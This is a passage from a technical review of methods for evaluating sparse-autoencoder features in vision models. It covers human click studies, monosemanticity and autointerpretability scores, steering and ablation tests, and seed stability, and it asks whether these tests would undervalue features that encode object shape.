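| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The ViT-B trained with labels did better on clicks, plausibility and agreement than the four models of similar size trained in other ways. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but clicked least accurately for them, so people's confidence that they understand a feature is poor evidence that they do.

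ViT-B's lead depends on how researchers locate a feature. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with heat maps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. People may also click on the main object out of habit, which would score well whenever the feature depends on that object. Asking some participants to click without first seeing the feature would show how much this habit affects the scores.

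Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and performance on classification, segmentation or grouping patches into objects. They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish this. Even the large correlation between plausibility and segmentation, −0.77, was not statistically significant.

### Scores that need no participants

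Human studies are slow, so most researchers rely on automatic scores. Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced the monosemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* and checked it against human judgements. The score is high if the images that activate a feature resemble one another. In the version that Chiaburu and colleagues use, it is

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{l\neq i} a_i\, a_l\, S_{il}.$$

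Here $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $n$ is the number of images. $S_{il}$ is the cosine similarity between a different vision model's embeddings of images $i$ and $l$.

The sum counts only pairs of images on which the feature is active, but the formula divides by the total number of pairs. A rarely active feature therefore gets a low score however similar its images are. Suppose a feature has full strength on 10 of 100 images, which look identical, and is inactive on the rest. Its score is 90/9,900, or about 0.009. A feature that has full strength on all 100 images scores 0.3 if their average similarity is 0.3, although nobody could name what it represents.

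The results of Chiaburu and colleagues fit this pattern. They tested three types of SAE with three vision models and three data sets. In all nine combinations of model and data set, monosemanticity was highest for the SAE with the most active atoms and lowest for the one with the fewest. No average score exceeded 0.106, while Pach and colleagues had reported about 0.1 to 0.6 for SAEs trained on whole-image embeddings. The rarity of the features may explain part of that gap.

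Chiaburu and colleagues also adapted the autointerpretability score from research on language models. It measures how well a verbal explanation predicts a feature's activations:

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and average the feature's activations within each cell.
2. Ask a captioning model to describe each cell on its own. The prompt requests the "texture, shapes, and colors visible in this close-up image".
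3. Find the ten images with the highest mean activation. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, and ask what the feature responds to.
4. Give a language model this explanation and the captions for the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in every cell.
5. Compute the correlation between the 160 predictions and the true activations.

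In one example, the explanation was "green vegetation", with details about leaves and grass, and the correlation was 0.76. Shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the captions matter.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the score with human performance on two features, one for tree branches and one for water. Sixteen people looked at the images instead of captions, described each feature and predicted its activations on a three-point scale. Over 14 images, the correlation between the language model's scores and the people's was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be weak or very strong. The comparison shows only that people and the language model tended to find the same images difficult. Two features are too few to show whether the score ranks features as people would.

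All 27 SAEs reconstructed well, with $R^2$ of at least 0.89, but the average autointerpretability score never exceeded 0.44. Chiaburu and colleagues found only three pairs of metrics with a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction. Two of these correlations had the opposite sign to the one the linear representation hypothesis predicts. For example, sparser codes went with dictionaries whose atoms overlapped more, whereas under the hypothesis they should go with nearly perpendicular atoms. Monosemanticity and autointerpretability did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other metric.

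This is good evidence against relying on a single score, but weaker evidence about sparse dictionaries in general. The L1 and TopK SAEs used about 50% and 20% of their 12,288 atoms at once, several times the number of dimensions in a token. The matching-pursuit SAE used 100 atoms and had the best autointerpretability score in six of the nine combinations. Each type of SAE also had almost the same sparsity everywhere, so the correlations with sparsity do little more than compare three designs.

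### Comparing models and using labels

In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng tested how much such scores depend on the vision model rather than the SAE. They ran five ViT-B models on the same ImageNet images, trained 60 SAEs on the activations, and scored the SAEs on seven metrics. The choice of vision model explained more than 90% of the variance on three metrics and more than 60% on five. Reconstruction error was the only metric for which the SAE's settings mattered most. Scores from one vision model may therefore reflect that model more than the SAE design, and conclusions about CLIP's features may not apply to DINOv2's.

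Across the vision models, reconstruction error was also a poor predictor of how well the SAEs preserved performance on other tasks. Monosemanticity did not predict how well features distinguished similar classes. A feature can, for example, be active consistently on all small brown birds without helping to tell one species from another.

ViSAEBench includes a metric for spatial coherence, on which the features of a masked autoencoder had no more spatial structure than chance, while those of the other four models were strongly structured. Masked autoencoders also gave the weakest signal when Li and colleagues probed models for whether two patches belonged to the same object. Low coherence may therefore reflect a real difference in what the model represents.

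Researchers can also compare features with concepts that people have labelled in images, as Network Dissection did for neurons. Chiaburu and colleagues report that Klotz and colleagues did this for SAEs in 2026, using annotated concepts from bird photographs and from COCO. The result doesn't depend on a language model's guess, but a feature for a relation between parts can match a label only if the annotators labelled that relation.

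### Suppressing and steering features

To find out whether a feature affects the model's output, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, change its strength and let the model continue. They encode an activation, change one entry of the code, decode it, and add back the original reconstruction error. If the entry for atom $D_k$ changes from $z_k$ to $z_k'$, the new activation is

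$$a' = a + (z_k' - z_k)\,D_k .$$

Only the chosen feature's contribution changes, so the SAE's own errors cannot cause a change in the output.

In one example, a linear classifier using CLIP's features identified a blue jay. Suppressing a feature for blue feathers changed the answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Stevens and colleagues also suppressed a sand feature on every patch in DINOv2. The segmentation classifier then labelled the sand as earth or water, while its labels for other regions hardly changed.

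These examples show that the two features affect the output as their names suggest. They don't show how often features do so, because Stevens and colleagues present selected cases and interactive demonstrations instead of a success rate over many features. The method also leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, so if the model's information about the arrangement of parts is in that error, suppressing features one by one would never reveal it.

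*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) added controls to this kind of test on a ConvNeXt network that classifies aircraft. Sharma compared suppressing a chosen feature with suppressing a random one and with inserting the SAE's unaltered reconstruction. Sharma chose eight features, including landing gear, fuselage windows and biplane struts, partly because they were easy to interpret, so they are not a fair sample of the dictionary. Some of the dictionary's features responded to a part together with its surroundings.

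*Steering* means raising a feature instead of suppressing it. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* sets a feature to the same high strength on every patch and compares the image with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. If $P_w$ and $\tilde P_w$ are the probabilities that CLIP gives word $w$ before and after steering, the feature's steerability is essentially

$$\sum_{w} (\tilde P_w - P_w)^2,$$

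averaged over images. If steering moves nearly all the probability from many words to a single new one, the score is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten words, the score is about 0.1, the threshold the researchers used.

Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 passed this threshold, and about 100 moved all the probability to one concept, such as "dragon". A similar share of neurons was steerable. A sample of about 12,000 features, a quarter of the dictionary, gave access to about 550 concepts, while a sample of 192 neurons, a quarter of the layer, gave access to about 50. The SAE's wider coverage therefore comes from its size, not from more concepts per direction.

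The researchers consider that when a feature had little effect or affected many words, CLIP might not use it, the vocabulary might lack the right word, or the feature might only work together with others. A strength of 150 may also push the activation far outside its usual range, so failing to steer the output is weak evidence that a feature is meaningless.

Suppressing groups of features gave more practical results. When CLIP classified the gender of celebrities, suppressing features for blond hair raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 77.8% to 81.1%. On pictures of birds with misleading backgrounds, suppressing features for land and water raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6%. When the researchers accepted small losses in the other groups, the best results were 86.7% and 36.6%. Features spread over a background, like those with a clear location, can evidently affect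 the results of this kind of test.

### Random directions and other seeds

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) combined ablation with a test of stability. Earlier comparisons between training runs matched features by the similarity of their directions. But two features with the same direction can be active on different patches, so removing one may affect the model differently from removing the other.

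Li trained five SAEs from different random seeds in each of three settings and matched their features by direction. For each pair, Li removed the first feature and, separately, its match, and recorded how every output token changed. If $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the two changes, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. If the second change has the same direction as the first but half its size, the pair just passes.

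As a control, Li trained SAEs whose atoms kept their random starting directions, so that only the encoder could learn.

| Setting | Active atoms per token | Variance explained | Variance explained with random atoms | Matched pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 89.5% | 81.5% | 11.9% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 90.4% | 86.0% | 41.3% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 76 | 95.5% | 89.3% | 69.9% |

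Random atoms explained over 80% of the variance in every setting, though they needed two to five times as many active atoms. An $R^2$ of 80 or 90% is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. The ablation test separated trained SAEs from random ones much better. None of the 3,200 pairs that matched a trained feature with a random atom passed in any setting. Li also shuffled the matches between trained features, and again no pair passed.

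The trained SAEs clearly recover some effects that don't depend on the seed, but most matched features in layer 6 of DINOv2 failed. The pass rate was low whether the permitted error was set to 0.1 (7.5%) or 0.5 (16.3%). The failures aren't mainly due to one SAE splitting a feature that the other keeps whole. When Li replaced each match with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features, the number of passing pairs rose only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560.

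Layer 6 lies in the middle of the network, where Doshi and colleagues' masking experiments suggest that DINOv2 relates distant parts. If so, the least reproducible features are in the part of the model that matters most for studying shape. The low pass rate may have other causes, since the SAEs at layer 6 also had the most active atoms, and a change there passes through more layers before it reaches the output. All the SAEs trained on only 4,000 images, so more data might make them agree better.

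Similar directions were necessary for passing in these three settings, but not sufficient. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with similar decoder and encoder directions failed. Li shows why by comparing what the two features add to the tokens at the edited layer. If $c$ is the cosine of their directions, $\rho$ the cosine of their activation patterns, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths, the error at that layer is

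$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

If two features have identical directions and equal strength ($c = r = 1$) but their activation patterns have a cosine of only 0.5, the error is 1, far above the limit of 0.25.

Stability and readability are also separate, so people can find a feature easy to locate even if another training run would not have produced it. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each of their six models and looked for features with a similar direction in both runs. Between 50% and 84% of the features had a counterpart, and counting only these features changed a model's click score by at most 3.3 points.

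### Would a real shape feature pass?

A dictionary feature that is active only when the parts of a wolf are in the right places would probably score poorly on some of these tests, or score well for the wrong reason. This is inferred from the tests' designs, because none of the studies above tested a feature already known to encode global shape.

The clearest case is the autointerpretability score, whose 4 × 4 grid happens to match the 16 pieces of an object anagram. For an anagram pair, the captioning model would receive the same close-ups for the wolf and the elephant, in a different order. A language model that judges each caption on its own would then make the same 16 predictions for both images. If a feature had an activation of 8 in every cell of the wolf and 0 in every cell of the elephant, the correlation between the predictions and the true activations would be zero, even though the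 feature distinguishes the two animals perfectly.

Photographs pose less of a problem, because the captions for a wolf would include grey fur, and the explanation "grey fur" could predict the feature's activations well. But it would predict the activations of a feature that ignores arrangement just as well. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed grid involves no understanding of the scene, and suggest that newer models could process the images directly.

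The grid score favours features with short reach, meaning those whose evidence is visible within a single cell, whatever area they cover. Chiaburu and colleagues scored the 200 features with the highest mean activation over all images, and this selection favours features that cover large areas, such as water.

The click test can give full marks to a feature that covers a large region. If a heat map covers a wolf evenly and is zero elsewhere, any click on the wolf scores 1. The test is more likely to undervalue a feature when RISE makes the map, because RISE hides random parts of the image. A feature that needs all the parts at once might be inactive under most masks, which would leave a faint, noisy map and give participants little to aim at.

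The strongest evidence for a preference comes from Colin and colleagues, who measured the locality of each heat map with

$$H = \frac{\sqrt n - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt n - 1}.$$

Here $x$ contains the map's $n$ pixel values, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is their sum and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Locality is 0 for a map whose pixels all have the same value and 1 for a map with a single active pixel. Across the six models, locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

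The anagram results are also consistent with the idea that features that encode arrangement are hard to point to. The ViT-B trained with labels has the best click score, but in Doshi and colleagues' tests a model of that type solved far fewer anagram pairs than DINOv2 and SigLIP, which have the two lowest click scores. However, this compares only three models, which differ in many other ways. The click test also used the features most important for ImageNet classification, which may depend little on arrangement.

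Other findings suggest that the scoring rules are not the only cause. Agreement also rises with locality, even though it compares only people's words and uses no heat map or crop. People may find compact features easier to describe, although the heat maps they saw beforehand could have had the same effect. Plausibility does use crops, which Colin and colleagues chose partly to reward specific descriptions. For one feature, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored higher than "stingray" on crops, while the two scored the same on whole images. But the crops don't explain the difference between the models, because ViT-B's lead over DINOv2 grew slightly, from 0.014 to 0.021, when Colin and colleagues rescored all the descriptions on whole images.

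Colin and colleagues also excluded features active on more than 10% of all patch tokens in the data set. This rule mainly removes features that are active in a great many images, such as those for position. A feature active on every patch of every image in one of ImageNet's thousand classes would stay in the test, because it would be active on only about 0.1% of the tokens.

Locality may not be what makes a model's features interpretable. Models whose judgements of similarity matched people's broad categories also had more interpretable features, with correlations of about 0.85 on one data set. Six models are too few to tell whether locality or this match with human categories explains the difference.

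Monosemanticity tests compare whole images, so they may favour a feature for wolves over one for wheels that appear in very different scenes. Steering tests favour features with a name in the vocabulary, and they apply the same strength to every patch, which erases any pattern in where the feature occurs. Neither kind of test would detect a feature for how the parts of an object fit together unless the feature also had a familiar name or similar-looking images.

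Suppression and Li's comparison between seeds are less likely to penalise a shape feature, because they measure changes in the output and don't require anyone to locate or name the feature. Researchers still have to choose which features to test, so a shape feature could be missing from the results because nobody selected it. Stevens and colleagues start from selected patches, Sharma chose features that were easy to interpret, and Gu and colleagues excluded features with much of their activation on the background.

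Researchers could check for a bias by testing a feature they already know is sensitive to arrangement. They could train a linear classifier on a late layer of DINOv2 to distinguish the two animals in anagram pairs, confirm that it works on new pairs, and treat its direction as a feature. If this feature scored worse than a fur feature with an equally large effect on the model, the tests would be biased against it. Li reports that Klotz and colleagues already evaluate SAE features with controlled changes to images. Rearranging an object's parts could be one of those changes.
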